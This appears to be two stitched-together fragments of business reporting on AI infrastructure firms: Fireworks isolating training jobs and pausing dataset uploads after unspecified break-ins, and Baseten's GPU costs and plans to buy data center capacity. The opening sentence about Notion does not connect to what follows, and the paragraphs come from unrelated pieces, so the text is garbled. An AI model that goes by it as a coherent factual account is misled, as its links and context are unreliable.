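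Notion showed how easily customers can move an unmodified open model to another provider, a weakness that training tools address. After the break-ins, Fireworks also had to make its training tools secure. It moved training jobs on Fireworks Lab to an isolated environment and temporarily stopped customers from uploading and downloading their own datasets for batch inference and training. Its Training SDK, a toolkit for developers to write their own training programs, stayed available because it does not retain their data.

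GPUs remain the largest cost. If Baseten has annualized revenue of $1.8 billion and a gross margin of 50%, it pays its suppliers about $900 million a year. Srivastava says the company plans to buy data center capacity. That would let Baseten keep some of the profit that cloud providers now make from its business, and would protect the company when rents rise. Depending on what it buys, Baseten could also bear more of the loss if the equipment ages faster than expected.
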